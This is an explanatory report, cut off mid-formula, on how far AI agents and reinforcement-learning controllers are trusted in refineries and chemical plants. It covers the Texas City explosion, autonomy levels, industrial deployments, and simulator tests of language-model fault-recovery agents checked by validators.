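# AI agents in hazardous industries: how much caution is warranted and how industry leaders are proceeding

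## What does an AI agent add to a plant that already runs automatically?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out several steps, including actions on other systems. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have run under automatic control for decades. Their owners must now decide whether AI should only advise control-room operators or also change flows, temperatures and pressures itself. A wrong change can cause a fire, an explosion, a toxic release or the loss of an essential supply.

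People in this debate often confuse a controller that has learned to run a single process with a general agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Looking first at a single piece of equipment and the control and protection around it makes it easier to see what either would add.

### One distillation column

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The lighter components rise as vapour and leave at the top, while the heavier ones run down to the bottom. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) described one at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The column split a petrol-like liquid into a light and a heavy part. It was 52 metres tall and 3.8 metres wide, and could hold about 586,000 litres of liquid. In normal operation, a pump fed it near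 the middle, a furnace heated the liquid at the bottom, and a valve on the outgoing heavy product kept the liquid level steady within the lowest few metres.

A unit like this is a major hazard because the liquid in it is flammable and much of it is hot, so a large leak can turn to vapour and spread before it ignites. Other plants hold toxic material, or run a reaction that releases heat and speeds up as it warms, which is why a chemical reactor that loses its cooling is so dangerous.

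On March 23, 2005, operators restarting the Texas City column after maintenance pumped liquid into it for more than three hours while none came out. The liquid rose to the top, spilled into the overhead pipe and burst from a vent stack, forming a vapour cloud that exploded. In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), the CSB reports 15 deaths and 180 injuries.

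Accidents on this scale are rare at any one site, and everyday safety figures are a poor guide to them. Texas City had a very low personal injury rate, which the CSB found had misled BP about the state of the plant. Precursors to the accident were common. Most earlier startups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the column, and the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents that nobody investigated.

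### The layers of control

The field devices are at the lowest level of the control system. Sensors measure the process, and actuators, mostly valves and motors, change it. A feedback controller connects the two in a loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The sensor sends a measurement to the controller, which compares it with a target value, the setpoint, and sends a correction to the actuator. If the column's level climbs above its setpoint, the controller opens the product valve a little further. These loops repeat on cycles of milliseconds to minutes. A plant-wide distributed control system connects them, and operators also work through it. Engineers call all this equipment operational technology, to distinguish it from office computing.

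In many plants, software calculates the setpoints. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual hierarchy. A real-time optimiser at the top works out the most economical operating point, and a model predictive controller below it steers the plant there. The predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the process to predict how temperatures and flows will respond to possible adjustments. It searches for the sequence of adjustments that comes closest to the target without crossing any limit, applies only the first, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. The feedback controllers carry out each new setpoint within seconds.

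Control-room operators in a highly automated plant still coordinate the automatic functions, supervise the optimisers, answer alarms and deal with disturbances, according to Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz (2022) in *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems*. Today's automation cannot handle most abnormal events by itself, so operators must choose a course of action, usually with limited time and incomplete information. The paper also attributes most plant upsets to human error, though it traces most operator errors to faults in the organisation or the design. Operators' remaining duties and their errors both come up in arguments for AI in the control room, since the work that automation has left to humans is also where they most often go wrong.

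The Purdue model, a standard map of industrial networks, numbers these layers from 0 to 5. The column's sensors and valves are at level 0 and its local controllers at level 1. Level 2 holds the distributed control system and the operators' screens. Site-wide systems, such as the database of past measurements, are at level 3, and the company's business networks are at levels 4 and 5.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine government agencies from seven countries and led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses this map to show where AI typically goes. It places predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A language model in that position cannot move a valve. Giving it authority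 over the process requires building a path down through the network, which adds a risk.

### Layers of protection

Plants have separate safeguards for when control fails. The simplest is an interlock, fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds. For example, an interlock can prevent a furnace from lighting unless liquid is flowing through it. NIST describes a safety instrumented system as a set of sensors, logic and final devices such as valves that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. This system is often fully independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one leaves the other working, though some modern designs let the two communicate. Engineers also grade how reliable each safety function must be. If pressure still builds up, mechanical relief valves open without any computer.

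Each of these is a layer of protection only if it can stop the accident independently of the event that started it and of the other safeguards. At Texas City, a single level transmitter supplied the operators' display, the automatic level control and the first high-level alarm, so these were not independent of one another. The transmitter was faulty and covered only a short span near the bottom of the column. At 11:16 a.m. the liquid stood at 20 metres and the transmitter read 93 percent of its span. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid had reached 48 metres and the reading had fallen to 78 percent, so the display showed the level slowly falling when the column was almost full.

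The first alarm had sounded during the night, and the operator had kept filling the column. A second alarm, on a separate switch, never went off. The column had no automatic device to cut the feed when the level was high. The relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum and stack with a combined volume about a seventh of the column's.

A working level switch, wired to shut the feed valve, would have prevented this without AI by stopping the filling hours earlier. An AI agent is a poor substitute for that kind of safeguard in a plant that lacks one.

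If one agent chooses the column's setpoints and also responds to its alarms, as an operator used to do, a single fault in the agent could both start an accident and disable a safeguard against it. The single transmitter created a similar problem by sending false readings to the display, the controller and the first alarm.

### What counts as an AI agent

Definitions of an AI agent vary in breadth. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the common one, a computational entity that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts on them. Read loosely, that nearly covers the column's level controller, which measures, calculates and moves a valve. Unlike the controller, which repeats the same step indefinitely, an agent chooses its steps without a sequence fixed in advance. To return the column to normal after a pump failure, it might look up the procedure,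 query the database of past measurements, run a simulation, draft a repair order and, if it has permission, write a new setpoint. The paper adds that industrial applications are at an early stage and often rely on predefined workflows, so some products sold as agents choose few of their own steps.

To compare an agent with the software a plant already has, it helps to ask what each is allowed to change and who can predict its output.

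An interlock can change only one thing, and anyone who can read its logic can predict what it will do for any input. A model predictive controller can change several setpoints, within bounds that engineers set. Its next move is hard to guess, but an engineer with the same model and measurements can recompute it exactly and see which limit or target produced it.

A reinforcement-learning controller is software that has learned by trial and reward, usually in a simulator, how to adjust one process. It can replace a model predictive controller, so it may have access to the same few setpoints. After training, engineers can run it on recorded data and see what it does, but they cannot read the reasons for its actions from its internal numbers or be sure how it will behave in conditions that the training left out. Researchers in this field also call their controllers "agents", which is one source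 of confusion with language models.

A chatbot only produces text, so it changes nothing in the plant unless a person acts on what it writes. Its wording is hard to predict, partly because developers usually build some randomness into language models so that the same question does not always get the same answer, as CISA and its partners note.

A language-model agent is as unpredictable as a chatbot but more dangerous, because it may change whatever its connections and permissions allow, from a maintenance schedule to a reactor temperature. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) consider language models unsuitable as direct controllers because the models may invent component names, propose infeasible actions or ignore valve limits. Their design leaves the feedback controllers unchanged. The language model proposes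 a recovery step, and a validator outside the model accepts or rejects it before anything reaches the plant.

In return, the agent can draw on a wider range of plant knowledge. Vyas and colleagues expect it to add most where recovery depends on knowledge that nobody has turned into rules because it is spread across diagrams, interlock lists and informal procedures. Operators now read and combine this material, which a model predictive controller cannot do. The researchers consider an agent the wrong tool where existing rules cover the problem, where the process needs a response within milliseconds, or where the possible faults are few enough for ordinary logic.

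### A ladder of authority

Whether any of this is dangerous depends on what the software may do without a person. The trade publication TechTarget suggests that buyers ask whether an agent is recommending, routing, monitoring or acting, and what it can do without approval. A scale with six levels makes the answer more exact. The table gives a hypothetical example of each level, using the Texas City column at a moment during startup when liquid is flowing in but not out.

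| Rung | What the AI does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reports | Points out that feed has entered for an hour and no product has left, although the level reading is falling | Works out the cause and the remedy |
| 2. Recommends | Proposes cutting the feed and opening the product valve | Decides, and makes any change by hand |
| 3. Acts after approval | Prepares both changes and sends them once the operator agrees | Accepts or rejects each change |
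| 4. Acts unless vetoed | Announces both changes and makes them two minutes later | May cancel within the two minutes |
| 5. Acts alone within limits | Adjusts feed, heating and product flow inside ranges that engineers have set | Supervises, and can switch the AI off |
| 6. Acts alone without limits | Changes any setpoint, and the alarm and interlock settings too | Has no necessary part |

On the second rung, which engineers call advisory mode, the AI recommends and a person decides and acts. From the fourth rung up, the AI runs in closed loop, meaning its output changes the plant without a person approving each change.

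An operator who is busy or absent blocks the change on the third rung but allows it on the fourth. On the day of the accident, about 25 people held a safety meeting in the main control room that ended around 1:10 p.m., four minutes before the liquid went over the top. Operators might well have missed a two-minute warning during that meeting, and a bad change would then have gone through as easily as a good one. But the third rung is not always safer, because waiting for a person is safe only when the plant can safely stay as it is. Had the AI been right that day, an unanswered request for approval would have left the column filling.

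The fifth rung depends on limits that the AI cannot change. These limits should lie inside the operating envelope, the range of pressures, temperatures, levels and flows that engineers know to be safe for the plant. The AI should have no control over interlocks and safety instrumented systems. An agent that can change its own limits is on the sixth rung, even if its supplier describes it differently.

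Conventional automation has long worked on the fifth rung. A model predictive controller, for example, changes setpoints all day without human approval. AI agents introduce the prospect of giving the same authority to software whose output nobody can compute beforehand and, with language-model agents, whose possible actions may be too many to list. CISA and its partners advise caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

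An agent's place on the ladder also doesn't measure its ability. A plant owner could keep a very capable agent on the first rung for years or put a crude one on the fifth. Ren and colleagues grade the capability of industrial agents on a different scale, with five levels that run from an assistant that retrieves documents to a system that improves itself.

Regulators, vendors and researchers publish autonomy scales of their own. The practice goes back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea, according to the short history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) included one in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023), which it followed with a newer plan in September 2025. The 2023 scale maps onto the ladder fairly well:

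- Level 0 means that the plant uses no AI, so it falls below the first rung.
- Level 1, "insight", covers AI that helps people with optimisation or guidance and does not affect safety or control. That is reporting, along with recommendations on minor matters.
- Level 2, "collaboration", covers recommendations that could affect safety or control, which a person checks and carries out. This is the second rung. The third fits less neatly, because there a person approves the change and the software carries it out.
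- Level 3, "operation", covers machine decisions under human oversight, which takes in the fourth rung and the supervised form of the fifth.
- Level 4, "fully autonomous", covers operation without reliance on human intervention or oversight. The NRC defined it by the absence of people and not by the absence of limits, so an unsupervised AI with strict limits and one with none would both belong there.

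The same level number means different things on different autonomy scales. In *What is IA2IA?*, Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, defines level 4 as most equipment running autonomously under certain conditions, with operators taking over when those conditions fail. On a maturity scale reported by the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, level 4 means autonomy in selected situations, such as switching to a standby pump when the main one is about to fail. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, defines level 4 as the user acting as an approver, whom the agent consults when it fails or meets a high-risk step. A company that announces it has reached level 4 could therefore mean anything from switching pumps automatically to running most of its equipment autonomously.

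A single level for a whole site also leaves out differences within it. Gamer and colleagues (2020) point out in *The autonomous industrial plant* that control-room operation, field work, maintenance and production planning may each be at a different level in the same plant. Even one column can have different levels for different operating conditions. For example, software may adjust the column's heating by itself during steady running but only report to the operators during a startup.

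## What could AI decide in a hazardous plant, and where does it already do so?

How much authority to give an AI depends on the job. People have weeks to notice a mistake in next month's production plan, but perhaps only minutes to catch one during a reactor fault. The table lists six kinds of work, roughly in order of the harm a wrong decision could do. For each, it shows the highest rung on the ladder of authority that published accounts clearly support, though companies may have gone further without publishing it.

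| Use | What a wrong decision could do | Highest rung in published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and planning | Waste money, or put a wrong number into a plan that people later rely on | Second: the AI drafts and people decide |
| Maintenance scheduling | Leave a failing part in service | Second |
| Setpoint optimisation | Spoil the product, or push the process towards a limit | Fifth: the AI acts alone within limits |
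| Start-up and shutdown | Overfill or overheat equipment at a time when normal readings don't apply | First: the AI reports |
| Fault response | Turn a small fault into a large one | Second at named companies, though one product offers the fifth for certain actions |
| Emergency action | Fail to stop an accident that has already begun | None: interlocks and safety instrumented systems do this work |

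### Office work and maintenance

Most language-model agents in these industries work on documents, simulations and plans. In May, the Chinese oil and chemicals group Sinopec (2026) introduced an agent called Fenghuo, which operates process-modelling software, does engineering calculations and can work on a task for several hours. In December, the US automation supplier Emerson (2026) announced agents that help refinery planners draw up plans and decide which crude oil to buy.

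Such agents cannot move a valve, but their mistakes can still matter. *Beyond Automation*, an article in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine JPT, gives the example of forecasting an oil well's output from a data file with missing column headings. An ordinary script stops, while an agent infers what the columns mean and carries on. This saves an engineer time if the agent guesses correctly, but otherwise it produces a wrong forecast that looks finished. The article leaves decisions about well integrity and people's safety with engineers.

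In maintenance, agents mostly coordinate work. According to TechTarget, they may help determine which problem needs attention, which technician should go and which part the job requires. Few companies use them in production so far, partly because outputs that vary from one run to the next are hard to verify. The main danger is that an agent delays an urgent repair. If it gave a faulty level transmitter a low priority, operators would be left relying on false readings, as they were at Texas City.

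### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

Closed-loop AI control has advanced furthest in the routine adjustment of running processes. The best-documented case is a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan.

The column separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points, using steam and waste heat. Using more waste heat saves steam, but the liquid level has to stay steady or product quality drops, and rain or a change in air temperature can upset the balance. Neither the plant's feedback controllers nor its more advanced predictive control had handled this adequately, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026).

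In 2018, Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its behavior depends heavily on the reward, the numerical score it receives for the results of its actions. A controller rewarded only for saving steam might let the liquid level drift. At Yokkaichi, FKDPP had to balance a steady level, product quality and the use of waste heat.

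Training by trial and error involves many bad actions, which no owner would allow on a live column. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out that a plant usually can't supply enough experimental data either. Developers train on a simulator instead, although the most detailed simulators can be too slow to generate the data they need.

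The project began in August 2020, when the plant belonged to the chemical company JSR. Yokogawa (2022) describes how engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained FKDPP on it. They tested the resulting controller against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then on live data. They also checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the engineers trained it again.

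For six months, operators reviewed the controller's proposed valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted, which put it on the second rung. The team then connected it directly to the distributed control system, which moved it to the fifth rung. Rules limited its actions, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. The team had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, and operators could switch it off.

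The controller ran the two valves continuously for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, without a manual takeover or any product that missed its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's production staff recalls that nervous operators phoned several times at first to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The AI can adjust both valves at once, which the staff say a person cannot do. That may explain some of those moves, but an operator can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar move is clever or a mistake.

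After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for about a year, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C. The version now in use works within 5% of the target level. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced in March 2023 that the plant had formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023).

They also reported that the same control model could stay in use after changes to the plant during maintenance, and presented this as evidence of robustness. But Yokogawa later described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Although the two statements may refer to different changes, they leave it uncertain how well the controller works on an altered plant without revision.

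The companies' best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions. The baseline, given in a footnote, is the steam previously used to maintain the column's liquid level, when operators worked the valves by hand. The figure applies only to that task at one column, not to the plant's total steam use. It also cannot show that FKDPP would outperform a predictive controller that already works well. ENEOS Materials had deliberately avoided that comparison by looking for a process that still needed frequent operator action.

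Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the controller had been in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems. Plant staff want to hold the level within 2% of its target. They also want to extend the method to the polymerisation plant downstream, where butadiene becomes rubber, but expect that to be difficult. Polymerisation releases heat, so a control error there could be more dangerous. *Optimizing Operation Recipes* tested reinforcement learning only on a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor.

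### Aramco's Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa's next major case is an acid gas removal unit, a larger and more hazardous process. Raw natural gas can contain two acid gases, carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, the second of which is highly toxic. The unit washes the raw gas with a solution of amines, chemicals that absorb both, then heats the solution with steam to release the absorbed gases so that it can be reused. The unit must circulate enough amine to keep acid gas out of the product, but circulating more than that wastes energy.

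In October, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP controllers were running this unit at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The company calls them AI agents, but they are not language-model agents. As at Yokkaichi, engineers first trained and evaluated the controllers on a simulator. They then introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until the controllers ran its core process. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, which closely follows the supplier's account, adds that engineers tested how the controllers handled disturbances and behaved near operating limits. The plant kept its existing safety and interlock functions.

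Yokogawa reports that the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that operators intervened much less often. It described these as initial results from an ongoing evaluation and did not specify the baseline or length of the comparison. It also gave no figure for hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas, which would help show whether the savings had reduced the unit's margin.

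### Optimisers in refineries

Refineries appear to have more closed-loop AI than these two cases suggest. The US company Imubit sells a neural-network optimiser that learns how a unit behaves from the unit's operating history. Every minute or so, it sends new targets to the existing predictive controller or distributed control system, within limits that plant engineers set. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, FKDPP sets the valves directly.

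PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, describes its use at the Big West refinery in Utah. One column there, which separates butane and lighter components from petrol, was too small. Liquid often built up inside and spoiled the separation, a problem called flooding, so operators ran the column cautiously. Imubit trained a controller through hundreds of thousands of simulations and let it adjust the heat supplied at the bottom of the column and the temperature of the liquid returning at the top. Throughput rose by 2%. Part of that gain probably comes from running the column closer to its flooding limit than operators had chosen to, which makes it more important that the limit is accurate.

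Imubit's overall reach is harder to establish. PTQ credits the technology with more than 90 applications in refining, but PCNE's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry* gives the same number for industrial processing plants generally. An article in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes similar controllers that issue new setpoints every few minutes on catalytic crackers, the units that break heavy oil into lighter products. Even a fraction of 90 applications would make Yokogawa's "world first" less remarkable. That claim rested on the company's own survey and covered only AI that directly changes valve positions or similar outputs in a chemical plant.

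Drilling is another candidate for closed-loop AI. JPT's *From Automation to Autonomy* describes agents that would continuously adjust drilling speed and the weight on the drill bit to save energy, but presents this as a prospect and reports no results from a working rig.

### Evonik's plants, where operators decide

The German chemical company Evonik has taken a more cautious approach at its plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, which process hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms (C4). The plants use a lot of steam to separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from similar molecules.

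Evonik's COMPAS project started with a conventional simulation based on physics and chemistry, which engineers checked against operating data. They used it to calculate more than a million operating scenarios, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The scenarios included conditions missing from the plant's records. Operators see a recommended operating point on a dashboard and decide whether to use it, so COMPAS is on the second rung.

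Daily steam use in the 1-butene process fell by an average of 6% after the dashboard's introduction in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing's report on a paper that Evonik researchers published in October 2026. Evonik itself reports a drop of around 6% in steam use per unit of product, which is a different measure because daily use can also fall when a plant makes less. Both figures compare one period with another, so other changes at the plant may have contributed. Evonik sees long-term potential for a reduction of 9% to 18% and is developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system.

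Evonik is also trying Imubit's technology in Singapore, again without giving it control, although the technology runs in closed loop at Big West. According to GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026), the models will advise staff on matters such as catalyst life while the partners establish a performance baseline.

### Start-ups, faults and emergencies

Operators most need help when a plant is not running steadily. In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Colin Hams of the US automation supplier Honeywell says that a person can actively follow only three to five items during a start-up or upset, while manual interventions can rise from a few an hour to hundreds. AI also has difficulty learning about these conditions from data, because plants have fewer records of them. The only documented start-up use among these cases is modest.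 Big West uses Imubit's estimates of product quality to judge when a unit's output is good enough to send to the product tanks, which saves hours of reprocessing.

In fault response, AI has so far only given warnings and advice. TotalEnergies has piloted Honeywell's Operations Assistant at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas, on a coker, which uses heat to break down the heaviest oil. The assistant uses language models to analyse plant data and advise operators, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. That lead time could be valuable, but the article doesn't give the number of false warnings or missed events, which is needed to judge how far operators should trust the forecasts.

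Honeywell's newer platform, Experion Cognition, comes closest to a language-model agent that acts on a live process. Its small language model turns a plant's written procedures into automated work instructions, and process experts check every instruction before operators can use it. The model generates nothing new while the plant is responding to a fault, whereas an agent would choose the steps itself. Hams gave the risk of hallucination, in which a model produces false information, as a reason for this design.

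The platform can also act in closed loop. For example, it can replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. That might have helped with the false level reading at Texas City, but a bad calculation would feed a false value to controllers that had been receiving a true one. Drift is also hard for AI to detect. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* reports that none of the agents in a test at the Swedish research institute RISE noticed a drifting moisture sensor in a simulated timber dryer.

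The petrochemical company Borouge tried Honeywell's technology in a live production environment at Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports a projected, not measured, 20% gain in efficiency and 20% cut in downtime. In June, Honeywell (2026) described the platform as making "recommendations and automated decisions", but did not specify what the agents at Ruwais could change. The trial therefore cannot be placed on the ladder with confidence.

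As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a language-model agent with write access to a live hazardous process, meaning it can change setpoints or valves at its own discretion. Several products are marketed as close to this. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise plan agents that would "recommend or initiate" corrective actions while personnel control critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. In July, Emerson (2026) introduced agents for power and water plants that make recommendations and leave operators in command. The Chinese supplier SUPCON advertises closed-loop optimisation, but ManufacturingTomorrow (2026) describes the underlying model as built for industrial time-series data, unlike a standard language model.

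Fixed logic and independent safety equipment still handle emergency actions. Sakura said of the Yokkaichi column that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

### What the savings can prove

Nearly all these figures come from suppliers or their customers. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article on ENEOS Materials, and C&EN's *Japan's Eneos uses AI to run plant*, a brief in a chemistry news magazine, attributes the benefits to the company without testing them. Evonik's steam result is backed by a published paper, but Evonik's own researchers wrote it. Suppliers also have little reason to publicise failed pilots, so the known cases probably look better than the average one.

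The percentages are not comparable enough to rank the technologies. The 40% at Yokkaichi refers to steam for a task that people did by hand, the 10% to 15% at Fadhili has no stated baseline, and the 6% at Evonik comes from a different process with its own operating history. The gap between Fadhili and Evonik is therefore not a reliable measure of how much an owner gains by moving from advice to closed loop.

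Savings are not evidence of safety either. Yokogawa plausibly argues that ending manual valve adjustments at Yokkaichi reduces the scope for human error, but it has not published a measurement of the effect. Four years without a model-related problem is a good operating record, but serious accidents are too rare for four years at one column to show how likely they are. Even a column that had a serious accident every 16 months on average would have about a 5% chance of getting through four years without one.

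The record also reflects the whole system, including the rule-based limits, the interlocks and the operators who could switch the controller off. A count of how often those safeguards had to intervene would be more informative, since it could reveal precursors like those at Texas City. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials don't give that count in their accounts of the column.

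## Can a language-model agent recover a plant from a fault?

No language-model agent is publicly known to have run a live hazardous process, so almost all the evidence about what one could do comes from simulators. Much of that research is about fault recovery, which means returning a plant to stable operation after something goes wrong.

Controllers keep a plant steady during normal operation, and safety instrumented systems can shut it down (a "trip"). Neither provides a way to keep the plant running with a failed pump or a blocked pipe, so operators must find one. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* that one symptom may have several causes, each with a different remedy. Operators may also face many alarms at once, and they get little practice with rare faults.

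A trip is safer than an uncontrolled fault, but it still carries risks. Alhazmi (2026) notes in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* that accidents concentrate in shutdowns and start-ups, and a trip leads to both. An agent that avoided needless trips could therefore improve both safety and output, but one that kept a failing plant running too long would worsen both.

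Engineers can program responses to the faults they foresee. The hope is that a language model, which can read the same documents as the operators, could propose remedies for unforeseen faults.

### From alarm to action

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) presents the most fully described design. The design divides the operator's work among six pieces of software, which the researchers call agents, but only the ones for planning and action depend mainly on a language model.

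1. **Monitoring.** Conventional statistical software compares measurements with normal operation and reports the fault.
2. **Planning.** A language model receives the fault and a relevant extract from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts about the plant as links between pumps, valves, limits and operating states. It chooses a state that the plant can safely move to.
3. **Action.** Another call to the language model turns the plan into commands, such as starting a pump or lowering a setpoint.
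4. **Simulation.** A digital twin, a simulation of the specific plant, runs the commands with the fault present.
5. **Validation.** Fixed rules check the simulated result against interlocks and the operating envelope. They can also check how long recovery takes and how fast the valves have to move.
6. **Reprompting.** If a check fails, this component tells the language model which one and asks for another proposal.

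If no proposal passes within a set time, the plant's safety system takes over.

That last step is easy to get wrong. Gill and colleagues described the same fallback for an earlier version of the design, but their published pseudocode sent the latest proposal to the plant after the retries ran out, even though that proposal had failed validation. This did no harm in a simulator, but in a real plant the validator would only have delayed rejected proposals instead of blocking them.

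### The loop in symbols

The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues expresses the loop in three lines. At each decision time *t*, the software first builds a prompt:

pₜ = Φ(xₜ, fₜ, R(K, xₜ, fₜ), hₜ)

Here x is the state of the plant, f is the detected fault and K is the knowledge graph. The function R retrieves the part of K that is relevant to this state and fault. The history h holds the reasons for any earlier rejections, and Φ assembles everything into the prompt p.

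The language model then proposes an action:

âₜ ~ π(· | pₜ), with âₜ ∈ A

The symbol π stands for the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible answer given the prompt. The tilde means that the proposal â is drawn from those probabilities. The set A contains the actions the agent may take.

Finally, the validator V gives a verdict:

zₜ = V(xₜ, âₜ, K, M)

M is either a digital twin or a table of permitted moves between operating states. The software applies the action only if the verdict z is "accept". Otherwise it adds the reason for rejection to h and repeats from the first line until it runs out of retries.

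This arrangement confines the randomness to the second line. A validator built from fixed rules always returns the same result for the same inputs, so engineers can test it without predicting what the language model will write.

The equations also show that the prompt and the validator both use the plant readings x and the knowledge graph K. A false level reading could therefore lead the model to propose a bad action and the validator to accept it. The single transmitter at Texas City was a similar shared weakness. This is a reason to enforce some limits entirely outside the agent, using separate sensors.

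### What a validator can catch

A symbolic validator compares a proposal with the plant's recorded structure. It checks whether the named pump exists, whether the plant can move from its present state to the proposed one, and whether the chosen valves and pumps match that state. These checks take almost no compute, so the agent can retry many times. They suit batch processes, which move through a fixed set of stages.

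A symbolic check does not predict how the process will respond. Suppose a reactor is too hot and its cooling valve is already fully open. A symbolic validator would accept a proposal to lower the temperature setpoint by five degrees, since the controller exists and the value is permitted. But the change would have no effect because the controller cannot apply any more cooling.

A simulation-based validator would reject that proposal. It copies the plant's current state into the digital twin, simulates the action and accepts it only if the plant reaches a safe state in time and stays there. The simulation is slow, so the agent has time for only a few retries and needs more specific feedback than a bare rejection, such as the limit breached, the size of the breach and the valve responsible. Vyas and colleagues say most real plants need both kinds of check because a fault often requires a change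 of operating mode followed by new setpoints within that mode.

Neither check establishes whether the agent had good grounds for its proposal or permission to make it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) requires each proposal to come with a record of its evidence, the hazard it addresses, the procedure it follows and the authority it needs. One serious failure rules out a proposal, however good the rest is. For example, a model might correctly identify a loss of cooling but recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading. The rules also treat verifying a reading, holding the plant steady and calling for a person as valid actions, so an agent can pass without intervening.

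### Results on two small plants

Vyas and colleagues tested their six-part design on two simulated processes, using two small, inexpensive OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. They ran each model on each fault ten times.

The mixing unit, based on a laboratory rig in Hamburg, fills three tanks and empties them one after another into a fourth. If the main pump fails or its pipe clogs, the liquid can flow through a bypass that has its own pump. The second process is a stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which a heat-producing reaction runs continuously. Feedback controllers hold its temperature, level and feed rate at setpoints that the agent may change.

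| Process and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: clogged pipe | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
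| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 reactor runs, and GPT-4o-mini in 23 of 30. For the mixing unit, the researchers report 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, but the five faults account for only 50 runs per model. The other ten are probably fault-free runs, which would make the results on faults 50 of 50 and 41 of 50. Ten runs per fault are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate, even where all ten succeeded.

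GPT-4o-mini's mistakes on the mixing unit all involved unnecessary actions. It never left out a pump or valve that its plan required. With the weakened pump, it chose the correct plan but also switched on the main pump, which the plan had excluded. Of the 184 pumps and valves it activated in those runs, 71 should have stayed off. With the faulty sensor, the planning step sent the liquid through the bypass even though the normal route still worked, and the action step carried out that plan without error. Both kinds of error could matter in a hazardous plant, where opening an extra valve can send material to the wrong vessel.

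When the cooling valve was stuck, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two retries, but it used the feedback and succeeded every time. GPT-4o-mini kept making proposals that failed the simulation, and none of its runs that needed a retry recovered. The validator blocked those proposals but couldn't supply a better one. The researchers counted these runs as failures because the plant had to rely on the fallback, which may still have kept it running.

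### When cooling reaches its limit

The reactor's fouling fault is a good example of the judgement that recovery requires. Deposits build up on the surface between the reactor and its cooling jacket. Engineers estimate the heat passing through such a surface as:

Q = U × S × (T − Tc)

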